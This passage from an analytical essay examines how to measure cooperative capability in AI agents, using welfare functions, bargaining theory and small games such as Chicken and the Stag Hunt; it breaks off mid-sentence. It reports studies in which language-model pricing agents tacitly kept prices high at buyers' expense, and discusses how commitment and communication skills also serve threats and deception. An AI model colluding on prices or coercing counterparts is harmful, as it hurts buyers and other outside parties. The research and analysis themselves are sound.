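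Without the minimum, always-cooperate still beats tit-for-tat by 9 when the co-players are fixed. Both candidates face the same partners, so baselines and averages cannot change their order. Always-cooperate does contribute more to the sum, because it is more generous.

### Generosity and skill

An agent that always cooperates may be generous, or it may be weak, like the one that conceded in the contract example, and W is the same in both cases. The Cooperative AI Foundation warns that cooperation caused by strategic incompetence could falsely reassure testers who take it as evidence that an agent is safe. A more competent successor with the same goals might stop cooperating.

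*Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022) describes an experiment that varied agents' concern for their partner separately from their competence. The researchers trained agents to collect coins in a game where the cooperative strategy is to take only matching coins. Some agents were selfish, while others also valued their partner's score. The researchers could also cause an agent to make errors, at five levels from none to the maximum.

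The selfish agents quickly became good at collecting coins, but they never learned to leave the mismatching ones, and their combined score stayed at zero throughout training. The prosocial agents learned to leave them, and their scores rose substantially. When the researchers made the prosocial agents more error-prone, the agents took more mismatching coins and their combined score fell. A low combined score can therefore come from skilled agents that don't care about each other or from agents that care but make mistakes.

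The most convincing reply is to tell every agent to maximise w. As long as they all try, generosity can't explain differences in their results, and the ranking in the Prisoner's Dilemma is no longer strange. With fixed co-players, cooperating in every round gives the highest sum, and any competent agent should find that strategy, so the game is too easy to be a good test.

Other games are harder because the right answer varies. An agent that wants the highest sum should retaliate against a defector that will learn from it, guess its partner's choice in Bach or Stravinsky, and keep its money when a gift would cost it more than the recipient would gain. A habit of giving doesn't help with the second task and gives the wrong answer to the other two. Across a varied set of games, W can therefore measure how skilled an agent is at serving everyone when told to, provided that the agents follow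 the instruction. A user who needs an agent to negotiate a contract wants to know how well it can serve one side, and a high W is only indirect evidence of that.

### Whose welfare counts

The games so far affected only their players. Now suppose two sellers offer the same product, which costs nothing to make, and buyers take Q = 10 − P units at price P. If the sellers collude, they charge 5, the price that maximises their combined revenue of P(10 − P). They sell 5 units and earn 25 together. The buyers gain 12.5, the difference between what the 5 units are worth to them and what they pay. If the sellers compete, they undercut each other until the price reaches 0, and the buyers take 10 units.

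| | Sellers' gain | Buyers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collusion | 25 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| Competition | 0 | 50 | 50 |

If the sellers are the only players, W is 25 for collusion and 0 for competition, so the colluding agents look much more capable. Including the buyers reverses the order. The phrase "all players" is ambiguous here, because buyers who only respond to a price are easy to treat as part of the environment. The constrained-goal definition can also leave out the buyers if κ protects only co-players.

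Dafoe and colleagues write that cooperation by definition benefits those who take part but can harm everyone else, as when bidders rig an auction or students share answers during an exam. Still, they suggest as a working hypothesis that large and widely shared increases in cooperative competence tend to make people better off overall. One of their arguments is that the direct gains from cooperation will often outweigh the harm to outsiders. Another is that improvements in coercive skill tend to cancel out when everybody has them, while improvements in cooperative skill add up.

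The market example gives a reason to spread cooperative capability widely. If only the sellers can organise, they gain 25 and the buyers lose 37.5. If the buyers can organise too, they could offer the sellers a fixed payment of 30 in return for a price of 0. The sellers would then get 30 instead of 25, and the buyers would keep 20 instead of 12.5. But a tester scoring the two colluding sellers must still decide whether to count the buyers' welfare.

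A benchmark designer can avoid part of the problem by choosing the right game. *Welfare Diplomacy* favours games in which the best outcomes for everyone involve little betrayal and few collusive deals at other players' expense. It calls such deals "not globally cooperative". This protects those outside a deal only if they are players in the game.

Collusion between AI agents is no longer hypothetical. Economists use the term *autonomous algorithmic collusion* for cases where pricing programs keep prices above the competitive level although nobody designed them to collude. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reports that Fish and colleagues studied this in language models and describe their experiment as the first of its kind.

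In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) had language models set prices for two sellers of identical goods. In each period, the cheaper seller got all the customers, and the sellers split them if their prices were equal. Competition in such a market should push prices down almost to cost. The researchers compared several ways of using the models. In one, the model chose a price every period after seeing the full recent history, including its rival's prices. In another, it saw only a summary of its own results and chose a range of prices, each with a probability, for the next 25 periods.

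When two agents of the first kind met, prices stayed high and buyers kept only 15% of the total gain from trade. When two of the second kind met, prices fell close to cost and buyers kept 95%. Unlike the second pair, the first pair also had prompts that stressed profit. To find the cause of the difference, Bichler and colleagues changed one feature at a time in a related market with less similar products. Hiding the rival's price and summarising the history each roughly halved the excess in prices. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price made no difference. They ran each version only five times and the results varied widely, so the size of these effects is uncertain. They avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning.

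If W counts only the sellers, the agents that could see each other's prices look far better at cooperating, with 85% of the gain instead of 5%. Including the buyers doesn't correct this if w is the sum, because the total gain in this market is fixed. The price only determines how buyers and sellers divide it, so both arrangements get the same W. In the earlier example, collusion lowered the sum only because the high price stopped some people from buying. Bichler and colleagues found such a loss in the related market, where the high-price arrangement destroyed 12.9% of the welfare available under competition. For W to reflect the harm in the first market, a tester has to choose a welfare function that depends on how the gain is divided. Some of these functions would still rank the high-price market higher, including one that multiplies the buyers' share by the sellers' share.

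The question of credit also comes up in real markets. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) placed four sellers in a market, each run by a small model from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or DeepSeek. The agents could not communicate, and Lee told them only to maximise their long-run profit. Lee's index sets the sellers' profit under competition at 0 and their profit as a joint monopoly at 1. Over 20 runs for each combination, markets with four Claude agents averaged 0.79, four Gemini agents 0.72, four DeepSeek agents 0.24 and four GPT agents −0.15. The GPT average was negative because prices in most of those markets drifted so high that customers left, which hurt buyers as well as sellers.

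Comparing these markets with mixed ones approximates the swap that Stone and colleagues proposed. Replacing two of four DeepSeek agents with Gemini agents raises the index from 0.24 to 0.73. The same change raises it from −0.15 to 0.35 among four GPT agents, but by only 0.13 among four Claude agents. How much the Gemini agents contribute to the sellers' joint profit therefore depends heavily on which agents they join.

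They also keep little of the profit they create. In mixed markets, the DeepSeek agents earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini opened with the highest price and settled highest, while the DeepSeek and Claude agents charged slightly less and won more customers. Gemini looks like the best partner for DeepSeek when judged by the sellers' joint profit, but it earns less than DeepSeek, and neither result is good for the buyers.

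It isn't clear how well such collusion would persist among the more varied agents of a real market. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) predicts from a theoretical model that high prices are harder to sustain when agents differ in patience, because the least patient agent gains the most from undercutting. Lee found no significant average difference in collusion between mixed and uniform markets, although the market with one agent from each company was less collusive. Lee used each company's cheapest model with reasoning off or at the minimum, so stronger models may behave differently.

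## Small games that test goal pursuit under a cooperative constraint

The constrained-goal definition assumes that people want different things. A buyer and a seller can both gain from a deal without caring about each other, and each can send an agent that represents only their side. In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* (2022), the philosopher Michael Bratman argues that people who travel together or play in a string quartet can also have different reasons for taking part. He imagines musicians who have read Ayn Rand, the novelist who championed self-interest, and insist that they owe each other nothing. They can still play well together because each intends the joint performance and adjusts to the others.

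The definition can also spare the tester the difficult choice of how much one player's gain counts against another's loss, which the tester has to make to compute W. The tester can check that a co-player hasn't fallen below some minimum by looking only at that co-player's payoff.

A more practical argument starts from the earlier point that most people want an assistant that protects their interests. The Cooperative AI Foundation's course argues that agents can prevent disastrous failures of cooperation only if people actually deploy them. One exercise in the course is to explain why AI companies would avoid training their agents to dislike unequal outcomes unless outside pressure or an agreement between companies forced them to. A likely answer is that the first company to train its agents this way would get worse deals for its customers than its competitors would get for theirs.

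How often people use an agent matters even to someone who cares only about total welfare. In the earlier contract example, conceding raised the total payoff by 8 and bargaining hard raised it by 5. The generous agent therefore does more good overall only if people use it more than five eighths as often as the hard bargainer.

This argument supports only half of the definition, because it gives users no obvious reason to want a constraint. The agent that misled its co-player got 6 for its user, while the honest hard bargainer got 5. But if a co-player spots the misleading agent and refuses to deal with it, its user gets only 2. If that happens more than a quarter of the time, even a selfish user should prefer the honest agent. If it rarely happens, the constraint has to come from somewhere else, such as the law or the developer.

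### Rules about outcomes, means and games

The condition κ can take several forms. An *outcome rule* sets a minimum payoff for every co-player. A *means rule* forbids certain methods, such as threats, deception and broken promises. A tester can also leave the agent's behaviour unrestricted and use only games in which the agent can't reach its own goal without mutual gains. Smith and colleagues took this approach in their Concordia contest.

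These forms give the same answer in some games and different answers in others. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, while either can catch a hare alone. Dafoe and colleagues give it these payoffs, again with the focal agent's first:

| | Co-player hunts stag | Co-player hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Focal agent hunts stag | 1, 1 | −1.2, 0 |
| Focal agent hunts hare | 0, −1.2 | 0, 0 |

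An agent that expects its co-player to hunt stag does best by hunting stag too, so obeying κ doesn't lower its payoff. It also has no reason to lie. If it says "stag" and the co-player believes it, the co-player hunts stag, and the agent then gets 1 for hunting stag and 0 for hunting hare. The constraint doesn't change what the agent does in this game, so C measures how well the agent can predict and reassure its co-player.

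A floor can still change an agent's choice if the hunters can't talk. Hunting stag has a positive average payoff only if the co-player does the same more than about 55% of the time. An agent that puts the chance at 50% will hunt hare, and half the time it will leave its co-player with −1.2. If the tester sets a floor of 0 and applies it to every result, the agent has to hunt stag and accept an average of −0.1. That is harsh on an agent that made a reasonable guess, so it seems better to apply the floor to the result the agent could have expected, or to let the players communicate.

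### Paying to obey

Obeying a floor greatly lowers an agent's payoff in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. With the earlier payoffs, defecting always earns the agent 0.5 more than cooperating. An unconstrained agent therefore defects every time, and averages 0.75 if half of its co-players cooperate.

With a floor of 0 on the other player's payoff, an agent can't defect on a cooperator, who would get −0.5, but it can defect on a defector, who would get 0. An agent that can tell the two apart averages 0.5, while one that can't must cooperate with everyone to avoid breaking the floor and averages 0.25.

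| Agent | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Under no constraint | 0.75 |
| Obeys the floor and can recognise defectors | 0.5 |
| Obeys the floor and can't recognise defectors | 0.25 |

The fall from 0.75 to 0.5 comes from obeying κ, however skilled the agent is, and the further fall to 0.25 comes from a lack of skill. If a tester lets agents play this game without telling them to obey κ, the results depend on whether they are willing to accept the first loss as well as on how good they are at reading others. Here too, the tester can instruct every agent to obey κ and compare only those that do.

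A means rule, by contrast, allows an agent to say nothing and then defect, since this involves no threat, lie or broken promise. The agent can therefore still average 0.75. The rule matters once the players can talk, and then it may even help the agent that follows it. The philosopher Raimo Tuomela points out in *What Is Cooperation?* (1993) that binding agreements are hard to reach in the Prisoner's Dilemma because each player has a reason to back out once they believe the other will contribute. Dafoe and colleagues' solution is to commit to cooperating if and only if the other player does.

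An agent can make that offer if others know that it keeps its promises. Its co-player then has to choose between mutual cooperation, worth 1, and mutual defection, worth 0, so a self-interested co-player cooperates. A known liar can't make the same offer and ends up with 0, so in this case a ban on breaking promises raises the agent's payoff.

A tester who restricts the games instead would leave out the single round, since the agent can get its best result, 1.5, only at its co-player's expense. Ten rounds against tit-for-tat would be suitable, because the agent needs its partner's cooperation to do well. The tester also has to choose the co-players carefully, and would exclude a partner that always cooperates, because defecting against it for all ten rounds earns 15 instead of 10.

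### Taking the larger share in Chicken

Chicken is a harder case for the definition. When both drivers swerve, each gets 1. Suppose the focal driver visibly locks its steering wheel so that it can only go straight. The other driver can then get 0.5 by swerving or 0 by crashing, so it swerves. The focal driver gets 1.5, which is 0.5 more than if both had swerved, and the other driver loses the same amount.

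Locking the wheel leaves the sum of the payoffs at 2, so the welfare definition with w as the sum doesn't penalise it. A floor of 0 or 0.5 doesn't forbid it either. Chicken may pass as a game that requires mutual gains, because both drivers are better off than if they had crashed. A tester who includes Chicken for that reason will give the highest score to the driver who locks the wheel. With a floor this low, only a rule about means can forbid the move.

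A higher floor would forbid it too, but where to put the floor depends on what the other driver could otherwise have expected. Dafoe and colleagues describe the commitment to drive straight as a way of averting disaster, which makes sense if the drivers would otherwise crash. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, each swerves half the time, they crash in a quarter of games, and each averages 0.75. Locking the wheel then raises the sum from 1.5 to 2 but lowers the other driver's payoff by 0.25. If both would have swerved, it lowers the other driver's payoff by 0.5 and leaves the sum unchanged. A tester who sets the floor at 0, 0.75 or 1 is in effect choosing a crash, random play or mutual swerving as the fair comparison.

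A means rule may not cover the case either. A ban on deception doesn't apply, because the agent is honest about what it is going to do. A ban on threats applies only if locking the wheel is a threat. A tester could define a threat as a commitment to do something that would hurt both players, made in order to change what the other one does. Locking the wheel fits this definition, because if the other driver goes straight anyway, the agent gets 0 when it could have swerved for 0.5. The conditional offer in the Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't fit, because defecting against a defector is better for the agent than cooperating (0 against −0.5).

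But this definition of a threat also covers some useful punishments. A supplier who vows never again to deal with customers who cheat gives up future profit to hurt them, and the vow helps keep trade honest. Dafoe and colleagues note that punishment is often critical for sustaining cooperation, and that people sign contracts partly to expose themselves to punishment if they break them. The Cooperative AI Foundation gives punitiveness as an example of a tendency that can promote either cooperation or conflict, depending on context. A ban on threats should probably exempt the enforcement of agreements that both sides made freely.

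The results for the three games, with a floor of 0, are as follows.

| | Outcome rule | Means rule | Restricted games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | Idle if the hunters can coordinate | Idle | Included |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, one round | Forbids defecting on a cooperator | Allows defecting without a promise | Left out |
| Chicken | Allows locking the wheel | Forbids it if it counts as a threat | Included if a crash is the comparison |

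### Is the definition circular?

Defining cooperative capability by a condition of cooperativeness isn't circular if the tester can state the condition without using the word. Similarly, the rules of race walking require competitors to keep visible contact with the ground and straighten the leading leg, so a judge can apply them without first having a theory of what walking is. A floor on payoffs is easy to state this way, and a ban on deception can be too, as long as the tester can say what deception is.

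Bratman's account of acting together starts with two people who each intend that they travel together to Boston, where "travel together" is neutral and would also cover two strangers on the same plane. Each must also intend the trip to come about partly through the other's intention, which excludes a case where each plans to throw the other into the trunk of a car. Their more detailed plans must fit together, and each must respond to what the other does. Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity*, a short commentary on Bratman's earlier work, calls the insistence on neutral wording somewhat superfluous. But a definition of κ needs that wording to avoid being circular.

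The account also explains how helping can be part of pursuing a goal well. Suppose one traveller knows that the other can't manage the luggage alone, and the joint trip may fail unless someone helps. A traveller who intends the trip but doesn't help is being irrational by their own standards, whatever they owe the other person. A tester could check whether an agent helps by having a co-player run into difficulties halfway through a task. Failing the test wouldn't prove that the agent can't act together with others, because Bratman offers these conditions as sufficient and allows that joint action could arise in other ways.

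Tuomela's distinction between cooperative structure and cooperative manner matches two of the forms of κ. Some joint actions, such as carrying a table upstairs, are cooperative by their structure, because helping the others do their parts well also serves one's own interests in the activity. Chess, buying and selling aren't cooperative in this sense. But people can perform any joint action, including a game of chess, in a cooperative manner if they willingly play their part, take on a reasonable share of any extra work the activity needs, and are ready to do more than it strictly requires. Restricting the games selects for structure, whereas a means rule concerns the manner. Tuomela adds that a player who picks the "cooperate" option in the Prisoner's Dilemma or Chicken often isn't engaged in a proper joint action, because the players have made no agreement.

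This account isn't circular, but it leaves κ rather vague. Tuomela expects people with a cooperative attitude to give extra help as long as the losses from helping don't exceed the gains. Suppose helping lowers the helper's payoff by 0.5 and raises the partner's by 1.5. The agent should help if everyone's gains count, but needn't if only its own do. An agent that always counts everyone's gains will behave much like one that maximises the sum of payoffs. Tuomela (2011), *Cooperation as Joint Action*, allows for both ideas, since people can cooperate for the sake of their individual goals or act as members of a group that forms a "we". Tuomela argues that social science needs an account of the second kind of cooperation to complement the first. The constrained-goal definition clearly belongs with the first.

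Philosophers also disagree about whether people can cooperate under coercion. Tuomela holds that someone forced into a business venture may take part willingly, to avoid a severe punishment, and that the venture can then be fully cooperative. On his view, the cooperative attitude has nothing to do with altruism. Salomone-Sehr argues in *Cooperation* that people cooperate if they coordinate their activities to serve a common purpose and nobody undermines another participant's agency, for example by coercing or exploiting them. Exploited workers may be better off than they would be without a job, but Salomone-Sehr doesn't count their work as cooperation with their employer. On this account, an outcome floor is too weak a constraint, because everyone can benefit from an arrangement that isn't cooperative.

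One of Salomone-Sehr's examples has much the same structure as Chicken. Two footballers can score if they share the glory or if one lets the other take it, but not if each tries to outshine the other. One takes advantage of her teammate's restraint and gets most of the praise. Salomone-Sehr says that they aren't cooperating, even if both intended to score in exactly this way. By the same standard, the driver who locks the wheel presumably isn't cooperating either. In *Intentional cooperation*, Blomberg says that the relevant idea of cooperation is difficult to specify in advance, and assumes only that the participants can't physically force each other to act in a certain way. The driver meets that condition, since the other driver can still go straight.

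So it is possible to define κ without circularity, but there are several reasonable ways to do it and they disagree about important cases.

### Spiteful goals and different goals

A definition that lets agents have their own goals has to account for unpleasant goals. The Cooperative AI Foundation's list of relevant agent properties includes *positional preferences*, such as spite or a wish to end up better off than others. A simple model of spite scores an outcome by the agent's own payoff minus s times its co-player's payoff, where s measures how spiteful the agent is.

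Suppose the agent plays the Stag Hunt again with a co-player who hunts stag. If the agent also hunts stag, the outcome is worth 1 − s to it. If it hunts hare, it gets nothing but leaves the co-player with −1.2, which is worth 1.2s to the agent. Any agent with s above about 0.45 therefore prefers to hunt hare. The constraint now has something to rule out, so whether it matters depends on the agent's goals as well as on the game. A floor of 0 prevents the harm, but a means rule doesn't if the agent never promised to hunt stag. A restricted test would also exclude this game, because the agent doesn't need mutual gains to get what it wants.

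If both players have s = 1, whatever satisfaction one gains, the other loses, so they have nothing to cooperate about. Dafoe and colleagues would presumably accept this as pure conflict and leave the spite to alignment research.

It seems better to let a spiteful agent keep its goal, require it to respect a floor, and record the spite separately than to ignore the spite and score only the agent's ordinary payoff. Under that scoring, an agent that skilfully pursued a spiteful goal would look unskilled.

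The floor should then protect what co-players get for themselves, rather than how satisfied they are. If the co-player in Chicken has s = 1, it assigns a value of 0 to an even split, because neither driver is ahead, and 1 to going straight while the agent swerves. A floor of 0.5 on its satisfaction would oblige the agent to swerve every time, giving the co-player a better deal than an ordinary driver just for being spiteful. The welfare definition has the same weakness if w adds up satisfaction, including the satisfaction a spiteful player gets from malice.

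Scores for different ordinary goals are also hard to compare. Suppose one agent wants the highest price for a bike and sells it for $65 after a week, while another wants to sell it today and gets $38 within an hour. The prices don't show which agent is more capable. A tester could instead express each result as a percentage of the best one possible given the agent's goal, but the best result depends on κ. Against a driver who always swerves, an agent that also swerves gets 1 out of a possible 1.5, or 67%. If κ forbids taking the larger share, the most the agent could have got is 1, so it scores 100%.

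An agent can also get a high score of this kind by having modest goals. In Chicken, an agent whose only goal is to avoid a crash gets 100% by always swerving. The simplest fix is for the tester to give every tested agent the same goal, as Legg and Hutter do with their reward signal. The co-players can still have other goals. Assigning goals is also realistic for AI assistants, which normally get their goals from users.

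### Skills that also serve coercion

An agent that obeys the cooperative constraint κ during a test keeps its skills afterwards, and those skills can also serve uncooperative ends. The ability to make a binding commitment lets it offer a fair bargain in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but also force the other player to yield in Chicken. Dafoe and colleagues point out that to cooperate with partners whose interests differ from its own, an agent has to learn to send messages that others take to be honest and to notice when others are lying. Both of these communication skills are just as useful for deception and threats.

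Tilli recalls thinking that the standard list of cooperative capabilities sounded dangerous, and still thinks so, but adds that these capabilities are being developed outside cooperative AI anyway. In a comment on the same post, Lukas Gloor suggests that some traits fall between capabilities and values. Being good at building trust is a skill, but an AI optimised for it probably couldn't also be the best at lying. This is plausible for people, whose character is fairly stable, but less clear for a language model, which may be able to play either role when told to.

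Researchers who want the benefits without the dangers can aim for *differential progress*, which the Cooperative AI Foundation describes as significant progress on cooperative capabilities relative to dual-use ones. The comparison matters because nearly every useful skill has some potential for harm.

Making one-sided commitments and making joint ones are closely related skills, but Dafoe and colleagues suggest that joint commitments, such as legal contracts, may favour cooperation more. The small games support this when we compare three cases with self-interested players: neither can commit, only the focal agent can commit, and the two can sign a binding contract.

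| | No commitment | One-sided commitment | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, one round | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Chicken, otherwise played at random | 0.75, 0.75 | 1.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 |

The contract helps the co-player in both games, while the one-sided commitment helps it in the first and hurts it in the second. Contracts can still do harm, as when two sellers use one to fix prices, but everyone who signs has to agree. Dafoe and colleagues make a similar case for non-binding talk, because an agent can ignore a channel it finds unrewarding.

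A tester can look for dangerous skills by scoring a system with and without the constraint κ. In Chicken, an agent that can sign contracts and lock its wheel gets 1 under a ban on threats and 1.5 without the ban. The extra 0.5 roughly measures what it could take from others if it stopped obeying the ban. An agent that can only sign contracts gets 1 either way, so C alone doesn't distinguish the two agents.

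Perhaps this matters less if everyone has the same skills. Dafoe and colleagues hypothesise that widely shared cooperative competence is beneficial, partly because they expect coercive skills to cancel out, much as two chess players who both train hard stay evenly matched. They find this argument most convincing for coercion that only transfers wealth between parties. They also expect deterrence to often cancel out destructive abilities, and cite the restraint that leaders with nuclear weapons have shown towards each other.

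In Chicken, the skills don't cancel out. Suppose both drivers can lock their wheels and must decide at the same moment whether to do so. If only one does, the other sees it and swerves. If both do, they crash, and if neither does, they play at random as before. The choice of whether to lock is therefore itself a game of Chicken. In its symmetric equilibrium, each driver locks the wheel 60% of the time and averages a payoff of 0.6, compared with 0.75 when neither had the ability. They now crash in 40% of games instead of 25%. If both can instead sign contracts, each gets 1. The hypothesis is therefore more believable for some skills than for others, and Dafoe and colleagues say that it depends on the kind of competence and the social setting.

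Dafoe and colleagues also argue from history that larger cooperative structures seem to have been more effective than smaller parasitic or rivalrous ones, since single cells combined into organisms, and tribes grew into cities and states. But they think competition between groups plausibly drove all of these transitions. If so, some larger groups may have succeeded at the expense of groups that disappeared, and their success is better evidence that cooperation benefits members than that it benefits everyone.

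## What welfare economics and bargaining theory show about measuring joint benefit

The games so far came with payoffs already assigned, so two players' payoffs could simply be added. For real people and organisations, someone has to construct the numbers first. In standard game theory, payoffs represent a player's preferences, including those between gambles. If someone is indifferent between a guaranteed trip to Rome and an even chance of Paris or staying at home, the payoff for Rome must lie halfway between the payoffs for Paris and home. Choices like this determine the scale except for its zero point and the size of its units, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures with different numbers.

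Karpus and Radzvilas (2016), in *Team Reasoning and a Measure of Mutual Advantage in Games*, note that if a utility function u represents a player's preferences, so does au + c for any positive a and any c. Their example is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 2, while a player who defects on a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. The sum of payoffs favours mutual cooperation by 4 to 3. Tripling the first player's payoffs and adding 1 to the second player's changes neither player's preferences, but mutual cooperation now gives 6 and 3, and defection by the first player alone gives 9 and 1. The sum now favours one-sided defection by 10 to 9.

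### One choice, two scales

Suppose two agents can agree on option A, which gives them 5 and 1, or option B, which gives them 2 and 3. If they fail to agree, both get 0, and economists call this pair of payoffs the *disagreement point*. A tester could rank the options by the sum of the gains, by the smaller of the two gains, or by their product. The table shows the scores before and after tripling the scale of the second agent's payoffs, which turns A into (5, 3) and B into (2, 9).

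| | A and B, original scale | Favours | A and B, second scale tripled | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 6 and 5 | A | 8 and 11 | B |
| Smaller gain | 1 and 2 | B | 3 and 2 | A |
| Product | 5 and 6 | B | 15 and 18 | B |

Tripling the scale of one player's gains reverses the ranking of the options both by the sum of the gains and by the smaller gain, but in opposite directions. B still has the highest product of gains, because the change triples every option's product.

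The product has this advantage only if it multiplies gains over the disagreement point. If the tester adds 10 to each of the second player's payoffs and multiplies the raw payoffs, A scores 55 and B scores 26. The gains are the same as before, because the second player's payoff without an agreement has also risen by 10.

Testers can make the sum usable by deciding how the parties' scales compare. Adding up dollars in Project Deal, for instance, meant assuming that a dollar was worth the same to both colleagues. In experiments with artificial learners, the designer usually writes every player's rewards and so sets the scales too. Baumann (2022) judges outcomes by the sum of such rewards in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*. That is reasonable in a simple game, but when agents represent a hospital and a supplier, nobody has written down how many units of one party's satisfaction equal a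 unit of the other's.

### Harsanyi's argument for adding

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding utilities. His aggregation theorem assumes that each person's preferences over gambles follow the rules of expected utility, and that society's ranking does too. It also assumes that the social ranking agrees with individuals whenever they are unanimous. Under these assumptions, society must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of everyone's utilities.

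This matters for the welfare definition because W is the expected value of w. In an earlier example, the expected product favoured a gamble over a guaranteed outcome that both players would prefer. Harsanyi's theorem shows that whenever w is not a weighted sum, some gambles will get a higher W than alternatives that everyone prefers. A tester can avoid this by multiplying the players' average payoffs instead of averaging the products, but the score is then no longer an expected value of w.

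The theorem doesn't determine the weights. If the second player's payoff has weight k, option A scores 5 + k and option B scores 2 + 3k, so B ranks first when k exceeds 1.5. Tripling the second player's scale has the same effect as raising k from 1 to 3. A tester still has to compare the two players' welfare before choosing k.

The main objection to Harsanyi, developed by the economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark, is that the utilities his theorem adds up may not measure well-being alone. Suppose someone is indifferent between $40 for certain and an even chance of $100 or nothing. On a utility scale from 0 for nothing to 1 for $100, the $40 gets 0.5, so the first $40 counts for as much as the next $60. The first $40 may really do this person as much good as the next $60, or they may simply dislike risk, in which case the scale reflects their attitude to gambling as well as their well-being.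 In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) summarises Sen's complaint: utilitarianism needs meaningful differences in utility, but the theory of choice over gambles supplies only an ordering.

In *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism*, Greaves (2016) replies that "well-being" never referred to one precise quantity that utility could fail to match. If so, Harsanyi did as much for utilitarianism as anyone could coherently ask. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) add that economists who already rejected utilitarianism tended to endorse Sen's critique without examining it further. Greaves's reply seems to be a strong defence of using these utilities, but it doesn't help a tester find k.

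### Nash's argument for multiplying

In 1950, the mathematician John Nash looked for a rule for bargaining between two players who can agree on any of a set of outcomes, including lotteries between them. He wanted the rule to meet four conditions. It should pick an outcome that allows no further Pareto improvement. It should treat the players alike if their positions are alike. Rescaling a player's payoffs shouldn't change which outcome it picks, and neither should removing outcomes that the rule didn't pick. Only one rule, the *Nash bargaining solution*, meets all four conditions. It picks the outcome with the largest product of the players' gains over the disagreement point.

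Other rules include the egalitarian rule, which maximises the smaller gain, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, which gives each player the same fraction of its largest possible gain. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, compare these two with maximising the product or the sum of the players' gains. All four rules are impartial between players and avoid wasteful outcomes, but they differ in which other conditions they meet.

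| | Product (Nash) | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Smaller gain | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaling makes no difference | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Other options can't reverse a ranking | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Having more to share never hurts a player | No | Yes | Yes | No |

An example shows how the product fails on the last row. Suppose two players can have 75 each, either can have 100 while the other gets nothing, or they can use a lottery between these outcomes. Maximising the product gives them 75 each. If a new option gives the first player 100 and the second 70, it has the higher product, 7,000 against 5,625, so the second player loses 5 because the pair has better opportunities. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule would instead select a lottery that gives each player about 77 on average.

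A more serious objection to measuring cooperation with the Nash solution is that it rewards threats. In the choice between A and B, suppose the first player can credibly threaten to leave the second with −2 instead of 0 if the talks fail. The second player now gains 3 from A and 5 from B. The products become 15 for A and 10 for B, so the rule switches from B to A, which the first player prefers. This may be a good prediction of the outcome of hard bargaining, but it is a perverse measure of joint benefit, because the threat raises A's product above B's without making A better for anyone.

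### What the Pareto criterion leaves open

The Pareto criterion avoids comparisons between people because it uses only each player's own preferences between outcomes. It ranks both A and B above no deal, however the players' utilities are rescaled, but it can't rank A against B. It can rank one agent's results above another's only if no player in the test would have done better with the other agent.

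Even very lopsided outcomes can be Pareto efficient. Stastny and colleagues describe a game with two possible agreements, one giving the players 15 and 10 and the other giving them 1 and 11. Neither is a Pareto improvement on the other, because the second player does slightly better under the 1 and 11 agreement. Yet that agreement has a lower total, is more unequal, and leaves the worse-off player with less.

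Stastny and colleagues call it unreasonable because no impartial welfare function would prefer it. An impartial function must rate (1, 11) and (11, 1) equally, and (15, 10) is better than (11, 1) for both players. But this argument works only if the two players' payoff scales are comparable. Dividing the first player's payoffs by 20 turns (15, 10) into (0.75, 10) and (1, 11) into (0.05, 11). The lopsided agreement then has the higher sum, although the other still has the higher product.

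Impartial people can also reasonably disagree about which outcome is best. In an uneven version of Bach or Stravinsky, the friends get 4 and 1 if they meet at the Bach concert and 2 each if they meet at the Stravinsky concert. Bach gives the larger sum, while Stravinsky gives the larger minimum payoff. Choosing the concert by a fair coin toss that both can see gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which have the highest product, 4.5. Stastny and colleagues call it *normative disagreement* when principals train their agents separately on different welfare functions like these. If one agent maximises the sum and the other maximises the smaller payoff, they go to different concerts and both get 0, the worst outcome under either function, even though each agent is faithfully maximising a reasonable one.

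To test whether this happens with learning agents, Stastny and colleagues trained agents separately, using two learning methods that normally produce cooperation, and then paired them. The paired agents typically still cooperated in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and in a coin-collecting game with one obvious way to cooperate. In two games with several competing ways to cooperate, pairs with the same welfare function did slightly worse than agents trained together, and pairs with different welfare functions did much worse. In one of these games, some agents treated partners with a different welfare function as defectors and punished them.

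Scoring these agents with any single welfare function would have taken a side in the disagreement, so Stastny and colleagues scored each pair under every welfare function in the experiment, as a fraction of the maximum, and kept the best score. A pair therefore gets full credit for reaching any of the competing ideals and little for an outcome that falls between them.

Stastny and colleagues then built agents that accept several welfare functions and switch when they notice that their partner is following a different one. In the concert game, these agents failed to coordinate only if they and their partner had no acceptable welfare function in common. But flexible agents can be exploited. If an agent accepts either the sum of payoffs or a rule that penalises inequality, and its partner accepts only the latter, the two always follow the partner's rule. They regard this trade-off between robustness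 and exploitability as fundamental. The ability to accommodate someone else's idea of fairness is plausibly a large part of cooperative capability, and it raises W in these games, but a user who loses out may not want an agent that has it.

### Measuring mutual advantage

The economist Robert Sugden suggests asking whether an outcome benefits everyone, instead of how much good it does in total. A player's *maximin* payoff is the most it can guarantee itself whatever the others do. On Sugden's account, an outcome is mutually beneficial if everyone gets at least their maximin payoff and each player's participation is necessary for the result. This definition rules out sacrificing one player completely for another, which maximising total payoffs can require, but it doesn't rank mutually beneficial outcomes.

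Karpus and Radzvilas turn the idea into a measure. They start from a reference payoff for each player and calculate

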